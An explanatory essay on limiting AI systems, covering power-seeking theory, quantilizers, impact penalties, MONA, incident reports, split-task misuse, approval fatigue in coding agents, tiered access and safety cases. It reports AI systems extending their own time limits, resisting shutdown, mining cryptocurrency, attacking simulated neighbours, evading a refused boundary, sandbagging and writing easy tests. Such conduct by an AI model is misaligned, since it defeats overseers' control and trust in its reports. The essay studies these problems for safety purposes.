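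In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to the arrangements made by redistributing any given reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. If one choice keeps open a copy of everything the other offers, plus more, then at least half of the arrangements that favour one choice over the other favour the one with more options. Removing a limit often fits this pattern, because an agent with a network connection can usually do everything it could do without one, and more.

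Several assumptions restrict the result:

- It covers optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal.
- The environment must have the required symmetry, meaning that one set of options really does contain a copy of the other.
- Every arrangement of rewards counts equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A developer can reward an agent for switching off on request.
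- The agent must look ahead. If it cares only about the next state and the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the two directions at the fork are equally likely to be best.

Turner and colleagues also don't prove that an agent that seeks power in this sense will take it away from people.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later relaxed the first assumption by showing that the decision-maker need not be optimal. The result holds if changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker towards many different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. A model may instead have learned habits that earned reward in training, and the theorem doesn't predict how those habits will make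 the model behave in a new situation.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. He found no general bias towards gathering resources or surviving, and concluded that the case for expecting catastrophe is weak. One could reply that resources and survival usually keep choices open, so his result depends on how he describes the options. The bias towards keeping choices open is enough to cause concern that a system might try to remove a limit on its reach or computing power.

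### Limited means and limited goals

A system has a reason to remove a limit on its means only if more means would serve its goal. If the operator wants just 100 reports, and the agent can write them under its cap, then the agent gains nothing by removing the cap (V₁ = V₀), and even a small risk of failure makes trying to remove it worse than leaving it in place.

Bostrom doubts that a finite goal is enough to keep a system from acquiring more resources. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines a system told to make exactly one million paperclips. (The 2012 paper has an earlier version with 32 paperclips.) Afterwards, the system can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it has no other goal, it will use any spare resources to check again, and then acquire more for further checks.

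Suppose the goal is worth 1 if the count is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first count has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and each recount removes 90 percent of the remaining risk. The nth recount then adds

0.009 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹

to the expected value. The gains shrink tenfold each time but never reach zero, so a system for which recounting is free never stops. If each recount costs one millionth of the goal's value, the fourth is still worth making, because it adds nine millionths, but the fifth is not. A tiny cost is enough to end the checking.

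However, the system's goal has to penalize resource use. Capping its electricity doesn't create that penalty if using electricity makes no difference to its goal. Penalizing it for using the company's electricity doesn't discourage it from using somebody else's.

Developers might instead tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. The system could then stop counting early, but it would have no reason to prefer a modest plan to a drastic one that also meets the threshold. It might build a second system that pursues the goal without restraint, since that could be an effective way to reach 95 percent.

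### Choosing from what people would do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to exclude drastic plans without listing them. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her "quantilizer" starts with a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

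If q is 0.1, the quantilizer ignores the lower 90 percent of the distribution and multiplies the probabilities of the remaining actions by 10. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour.

This bound holds for any kind of harm with a non-negative cost, even if the developers never thought of it. Suppose employees who plan deliveries cause an average of $50 of unnoticed damage per plan. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would cause an average of at most $500 per plan, and one with q at 0.01 would cause at most $5,000. If one employee plan in a million involves getting around a cap on computing power, the second quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan might choose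 one every time.

A similar bound holds when an operator samples 100 answers from a language model and uses the one that scores best. No answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single sample. This protects against harmful answers only if they are already very rare in single samples, so it would offer no useful protection with agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

MIRI also says the method works badly if ordinary actions already tend to have extremely good or bad consequences, or if the system makes repeated decisions. With q at 0.1, a particular action can become 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely if the system chooses each action separately. Coding agents often take hundreds of steps. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the system must then commit to a plan before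 it sees the results of the first steps.

### Penalising side effects and gains in power

An impact penalty gives the system a reason to leave the rest of the world roughly as it was. In one version, attainable utility preservation, Alexander Turner and colleagues measure how much an action would change the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The system maximises

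task reward − λ × average change in that ability,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the penalty discourages the system from acquiring power it might use later.

Suppose an agent can do a job well on borrowed servers or slightly less well within its cap. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Task reward | Change in ability | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
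|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow servers | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −30 |
| Stay within the cap | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.5 the agent borrows the servers, and with λ at 10 it does nothing. The penalty has the intended effect only between these extremes, and the right range will differ from job to job. The developers also have to choose which other goals to measure. If they leave out a goal that the servers make possible, the penalty will be too low.

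Penalizing an agent for changing what would have happened if it had done nothing can also backfire. If the penalty covers an action's eventual consequences, an agent that delivers urgent medicine is penalized for keeping the patient alive, and it could reduce the penalty by making sure the patient dies anyway. Developers can exempt a task's intended effects, but they then have to specify them.

### Shortening the horizon

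The rewards for removing a limit usually come later, so training a system not to pursue later rewards should weaken its incentive to remove the limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead reward each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The overseer may consider long-term effects, but what happens after a step doesn't change the reward for that step.

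In one experiment with the training method MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because easy tests earned it reward in the second step. Under MONA, success in the second step did not count towards the reward for the first, so the model no longer had this incentive. Similarly, if an agent trained with MONA raised its own computing cap, it would get no credit for the extra work this let it do later. It would have an incentive to raise the cap only if the overseer approved of it or if it brought an immediate reward.

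The method can fail if an overseer approves a step without understanding it, or if an agent can raise its cap and finish the job in the same step. It also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't recognise beforehand. Most importantly, it only avoids creating an incentive to remove limits during this stage of training, so a model that learned to work around obstacles earlier may keep doing so.

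### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent with lasting goals. He expected companies to automate work through many separate services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Each service would have a budget of time and resources and would finish when it delivered its result. A translation service has little reason to secure electricity for next year, because its task will be over by then.

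This describes much of today's software well, but is less convincing for work without a natural end, such as running a company or defending a network. Customers may also prefer one agent that handles a whole project to twenty services they have to coordinate. Even on a bounded task, a service can benefit from checking its work endlessly, so it must treat going over its budget as a failure. If the budget is only an external cap, the service may still gain by removing it.

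*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that drops or postpones its less important goals when time or computing power runs short. The system can rewrite much of its own program, but the designers exclude the part that manages its motivations, because changing that part could let the system escape their constraints. Their prototype learned to hold a conversation with people by watching others do it.

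The exclusion works only if the rest of the program cannot reach the protected part by another route. Nivel and colleagues also wanted a system that operators could not control directly and that would weigh operators' instructions against its own knowledge. Such a system might give up some goals when power runs short but still reject an instruction to give up the rest.

### What systems have done so far

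The evidence so far mostly fits systems that take resources only when doing so helps them finish a task, rather than systems with a general drive for resources. A general drive should lead a system to take more than its task needs and to keep taking resources after the task is done.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic colleagues, describes the best-known early case, a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it kept starting new copies of itself until someone stepped in. The system could edit the code that contained the time limit, and extending the limit was an easy way to finish the job. It need not have valued time or computing power for their own sake to do any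 of this.

Shutdown tests show how much instructions matter. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the interference stopped. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete their assigned task, although the 7 runs show that an explicit instruction was not always enough.

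*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba about training an agent, describes behaviour that is harder to explain this way. Security alerts revealed that during training the agent had diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks. This looks more like seeking resources than the other cases do, but it was an incident, not an experiment. The agent might have been reproducing a pattern from its training data, which would have included many accounts of hijacked servers, and the incident doesn't show that it had any plan for the money.

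The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, seems to have been mainly an attempt to score well on tasks that no model had ever solved. An agent that can't achieve anything within its limits has a V₀ of zero, so by the earlier formula even a tiny chance of success makes breaking them worthwhile. Trying to complete a task can therefore lead to serious attacks, even by a model that shows no sign of seeking power.

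### Agents that run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied scarcity more directly by putting language models into a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and food provides 50. An agent can share its energy with a neighbour or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt gives the agents no goal, but it states that an agent without energy dies and that killing others is possible.

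In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated it with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they ordered a single agent to collect treasure within 20 steps, either along a safe path or across a poisoned area that would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked, told it was a game | Obeyed the order, safe path | Obeyed the order, poison |
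|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models habits of self-preservation. They describe the larger models as more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials. The models' behaviour across the two experiments also doesn't suggest a single instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour half the time but always walked into the poison when ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83 percent of the trials without food.

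All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

The researchers take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing a story and that a different opening suggested a different one. In one trial an agent announced its attack by saying "No hard feelings", which would fit either interpretation. Avoiding the poison is ambiguous too, because an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure may stay away because it thinks the task is impossible.

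### Does scarcity itself make conduct worse?

The experiment without food can't show whether scarcity caused the attacks, because Masumori and Ikegami didn't run the same two-agent test with plenty of food. In a longer simulation with food, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still attacked sometimes, so scarcity isn't necessary for attacks. That simulation also had many more agents, which makes the attack rates hard to compare. Once they had enough food, its GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while its GPT-4o agents kept exploring. An energy limit would probably interfere less with agents that stay put.

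The earlier formula suggests that scarcity can make a system more willing to break a limit. The report-writing agent could write 1,000 reports without its energy cap. If a tighter cap lets it finish only 20 reports instead of 100, the chance of success at which it should try to remove the cap falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. But a tighter cap may also leave the agent less able to plan an escape, which lowers its chance of success. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the system.

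Operators can reduce the risk by matching the task to the budget. Suppose an agent must write 100 reports, has enough energy for only 20, and gets no credit for an incomplete job. It loses nothing by trying to break the cap. If the operator instead gives it 80 percent of full credit for delivering the 20 and honestly reporting that it ran out of energy, it has reason to try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. But too much credit for unfinished work will teach it to stop early, so somebody has to check that the energy really did run out.

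How the operator describes the limit probably matters too. In the simulation, running out of energy meant death, and the prompt mentioned killing as a way to get more. A company's agent that uses up its allowance can pause until the next day. Describing the allowance as an ordinary budget gives the model less reason to act out a struggle for survival, although a description can't replace enforcement. If the cap is in hardware that software can't alter, the agent has almost no chance of changing it directly. It could still try to rent computing power elsewhere or ask an employee for a larger allowance, so an energy cap also needs limits on the agent's reach.

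Masumori and Ikegami are more hopeful about scarcity, and suggest that AI systems which depend on society for resources could learn to cooperate to keep their supply. This might work while people control the supply and can tell real cooperation from imitation. But in the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent cooperates only as long as that serves its goals better than taking what it needs. An agent that behaves well only because it needs its electricity supplier also has a reason to find another supplier. Bostrom warns that the behaviour of such a system could change as soon as its situation does.

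## How limits are lost through combination and competition

A limit on an AI system can stop working even if all the models involved behave exactly as their developers intended. Another system may supply what the limited one lacks, or the owner may lift the limit to get more work done.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Developers usually test models for dangerous abilities one at a time, which can miss dangers that arise when models are used together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed how this happens in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless on its own with an easy part that is plainly harmful. A leading model can do the difficult part but refuses the harmful one, while a weaker model with little refusal training does the harmful part but can't do the difficult one. Someone with access to both can complete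 the task, although the leading model never produces anything harmful.

In one experiment, researchers tried to generate working code with a deliberate security flaw for 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, never produced such code when used alone.

| Weaker model | Alone | Alone, with the job split in two | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
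| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

When one weak model did both parts, splitting the job barely helped and sometimes hurt, so the gain came from combining models. Llama 2 70B is the clearest case. Mistral 7B is less clear because it completed a quarter of the jobs without help, so it was hardly safe to begin with. The programming tasks were synthetic and GPT-4 judged the results, but an imprecise judge probably can't explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent.

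These models are long out of date, but success generally rose when either model in the pair was better. A model that was safe at its release can therefore become dangerous later without changing, because someone has published a better model to combine it with. Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing for such combinations as long as a model is in use.

Later work has looked at monitors that judge a whole series of requests together, because a monitor that reads each request separately may miss the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested fourteen versions of a monitor on harmful tasks that had been split up. Ten kept false alarms within the benchmark's allowance, and these caught between 78 and 96 percent of the harmful series. A flag is of little use if it comes after the last request, and a second score appears to reward flags raised at the right point.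 The version that caught the most harmful series did poorly on that score.

Monitoring is harder when a task is split over separate sessions. *Magnet* (2026) finds that such splitting can work across several subjects and model families, and argues for monitoring that follows a person or organisation across providers. Competing companies would then have to share information about their customers, which raises privacy problems. The detector in *Magnet* relies on a list of known patterns written by experts, so it would miss a new one.

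### Many limited systems together

Agents that share a folder or a message board can pool their permissions. Suppose a company's bookkeeping agent can read customer records but has no internet connection, while its research agent can browse the web but can't open the records. If both use the same folder, the pair can leak the records, even though each agent would pass a check of its own permissions.

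Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The company could instead add up the permissions of all the agents that share a channel and ask whether it would grant all of those permissions to a single agent. If it wouldn't, it should cut the channel or inspect what passes through it.

Narrow abilities combine in a similar way. An agent that can call AlphaFold, for example, has AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures as well as its own autonomy and general knowledge.

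Limits on speed also weaken as the number of agents grows. For n agents, the earlier relation between speed and damage becomes

harm before the stop ≤ n × maximum rate of harm per agent × (time to notice + time to stop).

In the earlier example, an agent that changed one file a minute could spoil 20 files before anyone stopped it. If 700 such agents go wrong together, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, they can spoil 14,000. To limit the total to the 400 files that one fast agent could spoil, each agent would have to wait 35 minutes between changes. If staff must halt the agents one by one, the time to stop them also grows with the number of agents, so the damage grows roughly with the square of that number. Anyone who runs many agents therefore needs a quota that they all share and a single switch that stops them all.

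Adding more agents doesn't overcome every speed limit. If a plan has 100 steps and each depends on the result of the one before, agents that act once a minute need at least 100 minutes, however many there are.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) states that several superintelligent AIs are harder to make safe than one, but gives little argument for the claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about more limited systems, which can be difficult to control when organisations deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. Shu and Wei describe how this could happen without any malfunction. Institutions keep sending decisions to whatever handles them most efficiently, until most of the authority is in one place. Proving every component correct would not prevent this concentration of authority, because it results from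 what people choose to delegate.

### Approving without looking

Coding agents provide the best data on how people treat limits in practice. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid approving every action. One is a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability. The other is a setting that turns off all the prompts, which takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations.

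Many users took the easy way, according to figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some commands run without asking | 49.5% |
| Users who had turned checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with checks off | 25% |

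Almost all of the rules were very broad. Some let the agent run any command, and many more let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless, so the 97 percent figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

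Survey evidence gives little support for the idea that developers working on real systems are more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers in safety-critical work reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Among developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so the survey can't show that awareness makes people careless.

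*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, so a company that widens an agent's permissions because users keep saying yes may be misreading those approvals. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary.

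Some approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files (some reports involved both). For example, a user who approves a script because its name is familiar also approves any commands inside it.

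### From approval to interruption

People also leave agents alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then shortened somewhat. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

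The growth stayed smooth when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users were probably also growing more confident and setting harder tasks.

Experienced users still exercise some oversight. They interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of attention, but stepping in can't prevent an irreversible action that is over in a second. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Among nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, Claude rated only 0.8 percent as irreversible, though it often couldn't see what happened afterwards.

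In August 2026, Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by making an automated check the default for many users. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It also ignores users' broadest permission rules, which restores some of the limits they had removed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

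The new default may lengthen the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. In the experiment, the check let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did. If nobody noticed damage until the next interruption, the longer interval would cancel that gain. That assumption is pessimistic, because people who approved requests without reading them probably weren't noticing much damage before.

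### Do tools have to become agents?

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this kind of pressure will defeat any attempt to limit AI systems to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky had proposed such "tool" AIs, modeled on Google Maps, which calculates routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide what to do.

Gwern's argument is partly economic. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. When a trading company's staff account for half the delay, faster software can at most double its speed. Removing the staff becomes more attractive as the software improves, even if the software is worse than they are in some respects. People may also stop being much use as a check. In chess played by teams of people and computers, human choices once improved the computer's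 play, but by about 2007 opponents were winning by exploiting the human partners' mistakes.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and look things up, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns to skip these actions when they don't help. But doing better by its own standard doesn't make it better for other people, as with the malicious delivery robot that gained a camera. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is one of the most capable resources its owner has.

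Eric Drexler's bounded services might compete with general agents, since a specialised service can be better or cheaper at its own task and customers can replace it without changing everything else. He doesn't dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage in which the importance of that danger is "assumed, not debated". The disagreement is largely about how much time people spend passing work between services. Translating a contract needs one handover, but repairing a large program may need hundreds, so an agent saves more time there.

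The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* objects that autonomy need not follow from capability, since developers can choose how much autonomy to build in. Claude Code's change of default supports this, because a company decided how often its product would ask permission. But the change also went in the direction Gwern would predict. His argument fits the evidence from coding well but has less support where mistakes are expensive and the law requires a person's signature.

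Competition does the most damage when other people bear the cost of an accident. Suppose an approval step costs a company $30,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing $5 million, of which outsiders would bear $4 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the step is worth keeping. But the company's share is only $10,000, so it saves money by removing the step. Making the company liable for the full damage would reverse its decision.

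### Limits that save money

The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that AI systems with limited capabilities are not always competitive. But its advice to match the model to the job is more likely to be followed, because the owner often benefits. If a small model sorts invoices as well as a large one at a tenth of the price, the company will choose the small one without being required to.

The saving from using a small model may not last. If the large model costs $10,000 a year and the small one $1,000, the company saves $9,000 a year. If prices fall by two-thirds every year, the saving will shrink to $1,000 a year after two years, and the company may then prefer to use one powerful model for everything rather than maintain a separate one for invoices. Someone would also have to test whether the small model is good enough, including on the unusual invoices that a fraudster might send.

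### Shared ceilings and tiered access

A limit that costs money is easier to keep if competitors have to keep it too. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million with a safety limit on their agents. If only one drops the limit, it earns $12 million and the other earns $5 million. If both drop it, each earns $7 million. Each company therefore gains $2 million by dropping the limit whatever the other does, even though both earn more if both keep it. A fine removes this incentive if the expected penalty is more than $2 million, so if inspectors catch half of violations, the fine has to exceed $4 million.

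In August 2026, the SAFE AI Foundation, an American organisation, proposed the SAFE AI Operating Point, a shared ceiling on AI capability and autonomy above which people could no longer keep effective control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) combines this ceiling with rules about who may use the systems below it.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Can users download the model? |
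|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Teaching people about AI | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| Exploration | Research, development, business automation | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Sometimes |
| Frontier | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records | No |

A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of mistakes in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The whole system belongs in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a modest model that controls a power station would belong in the frontier tier. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers and audit developers' claims.

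Frontier models are kept off download sites because a developer can monitor, slow down, repair or withdraw a model only while hosting it. Researchers have removed the safety training from a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

Formally, no system may have a capability C above the ceiling C_max, and the breadth of access X, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anyone, must satisfy

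X ≤ B(C, A, D, S),

where A is autonomy, D the consequences of mistakes and S the purpose and safety record. B must not rise as C, A or D rises, and it reaches zero at the ceiling.

Toh and Jain leave most of the difficult choices open. They give no value or unit for C_max. They list five dimensions that should determine it (capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics) but don't say how to combine them into one number. B could be almost any falling curve, so the formula allows both a rule that admits nearly everyone until just below the ceiling and one that excludes nearly everyone. A regulator would also have to split S in two, because a demanding purpose should narrow access while a good safety record should widen it.

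Toh and Jain's treatment of autonomy could make the frontier tier very large. They place systems offered for autonomous operation there, and they treat working for long periods with authority over outside actions as a reason to place any system there. Taken literally, this would cover many coding agents that people already leave running without approvals. Regulators would have to vet a huge number of ordinary companies or relax the rule, and developers would have a reason to describe their agents as less autonomous than they are.

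Toh and Jain acknowledge that the scheme depends on cooperation across borders and on institutions and testing methods that are still immature. Models will leak, and some developers will publish theirs regardless. Restricting the best systems also concentrates power in fewer hands. Toh and Jain hope to lessen this problem by keeping the exploration tier broad and giving outside researchers access to frontier systems.

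The scheme also rates systems one at a time. Toh and Jain expect the tiers to keep failures separate, because a failure in a learning system doesn't give anyone frontier capability. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a weak model that anyone could download did the harmful part of a task, while a capable model that refused harmful requests did the rest. Under tiered access, records of the frontier model's use might help investigators afterwards, but no provider would have a record of the downloaded model's use. A regulator could rate likely combinations as well as single systems, but it would have to revise those ratings whenever someone published a better small model.

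## How to test whether a limit makes a system safer

An auditor who has to place an AI system in an access tier needs evidence about what its limits achieve. In the case of the office agent whose firm cut its outgoing connection, the auditor could ask three things:

- Does the limit hold, so that the agent can't send anything out through that connection?
- Does the limit reduce harm, so that fewer customer records reach outsiders?
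- Is the limited agent more trustworthy, so that the firm has better grounds to rely on its work?

The barrier may hold while records still leak, because employees paste the agent's reports into emails. Even if the leaks stop, the agent may keep confusing two customers with the same name. The auditor has to attack the barrier to test it, and then compare leaks by every route, with and without the barrier, on the same work to find out whether it reduces harm. Judging whether the agent is trustworthy requires evidence of how well it does its job, including when the stakes rise or the barrier fails.

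### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. It distinguishes four kinds of argument and illustrates them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

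| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Why the AI system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | It might be able to, but restrictions prevent it |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of security vouches for the diamond | A credible AI adviser vouches for the system |

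An inability argument in this sense has to hold even if anyone can download the model and remove every restriction. Cutting the office agent's connection therefore supports only a control argument, whereas built-in limits, such as missing knowledge, can support an inability argument.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of claim that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited. "Control-based" claims rely on design choices outside the model, for example that the system can't reach the internet or can run only approved tools. "Intrinsic" claims rely on the model itself, for example that it can't work out facts beyond its approved knowledge. An inspector can check a control-based claim by trying to get around the limit, and sometimes with a formal proof, but the evidence for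 an intrinsic claim comes mainly from testing the model's behaviour, including under attack.

Lee and colleagues also count trained refusals as intrinsic limits. This is risky because refusing a task doesn't remove the ability to do it. Refusals are better evidence for a trustworthiness argument.

### Why inability is hard to establish

In an inability argument, a red team plays the attacker and lists ways to use the model to cause a particular harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe to test but necessary for carrying out those plans. For example, they might ask the model basic questions about weapons development instead of having it develop a weapon. If the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on correct examples, the developers conclude that it can't cause the harm. According to Clymer and colleagues, the developers must also show that fine-tuning would have brought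 out the ability, that the model won't acquire it during use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers.

A capable model can look harmless if elicitation, the way testers bring out its abilities, is poor. An argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do something needs an upper bound on its ability, but tests may give only a lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain agent tasks, in which the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and repeated attempts, but still treats its results as a lower bound because more elaborate methods might do better. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather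 than a ceiling".

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could detect it. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

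Training was still the most useful method. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This uncertainty hardly matters for an inability argument, because if one example is enough to give a model a dangerous skill, an attacker can supply it, whether the model was hiding the skill or learned it on the spot. But training on other tasks didn't work, so testers have to know which skill to look for. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that underperform for reasons of their own may be harder to expose than models with a password.

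Another check, which psychologists use to detect faked memory loss, is to look for scores below chance. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should score about 25 percent, so someone who scores 5 percent on a long test probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this check to small language models told to do badly. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the check could miss them.

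Even an accurate test can become outdated when someone gives the model better tools. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety. If an attack takes ten steps and a model can manage two, a tool that doubles that number still leaves it six steps short, but the same tool would let a model that manages eight complete the attack. Developers can also repeat the tests after release, but this helps only if they can still withdraw the model. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

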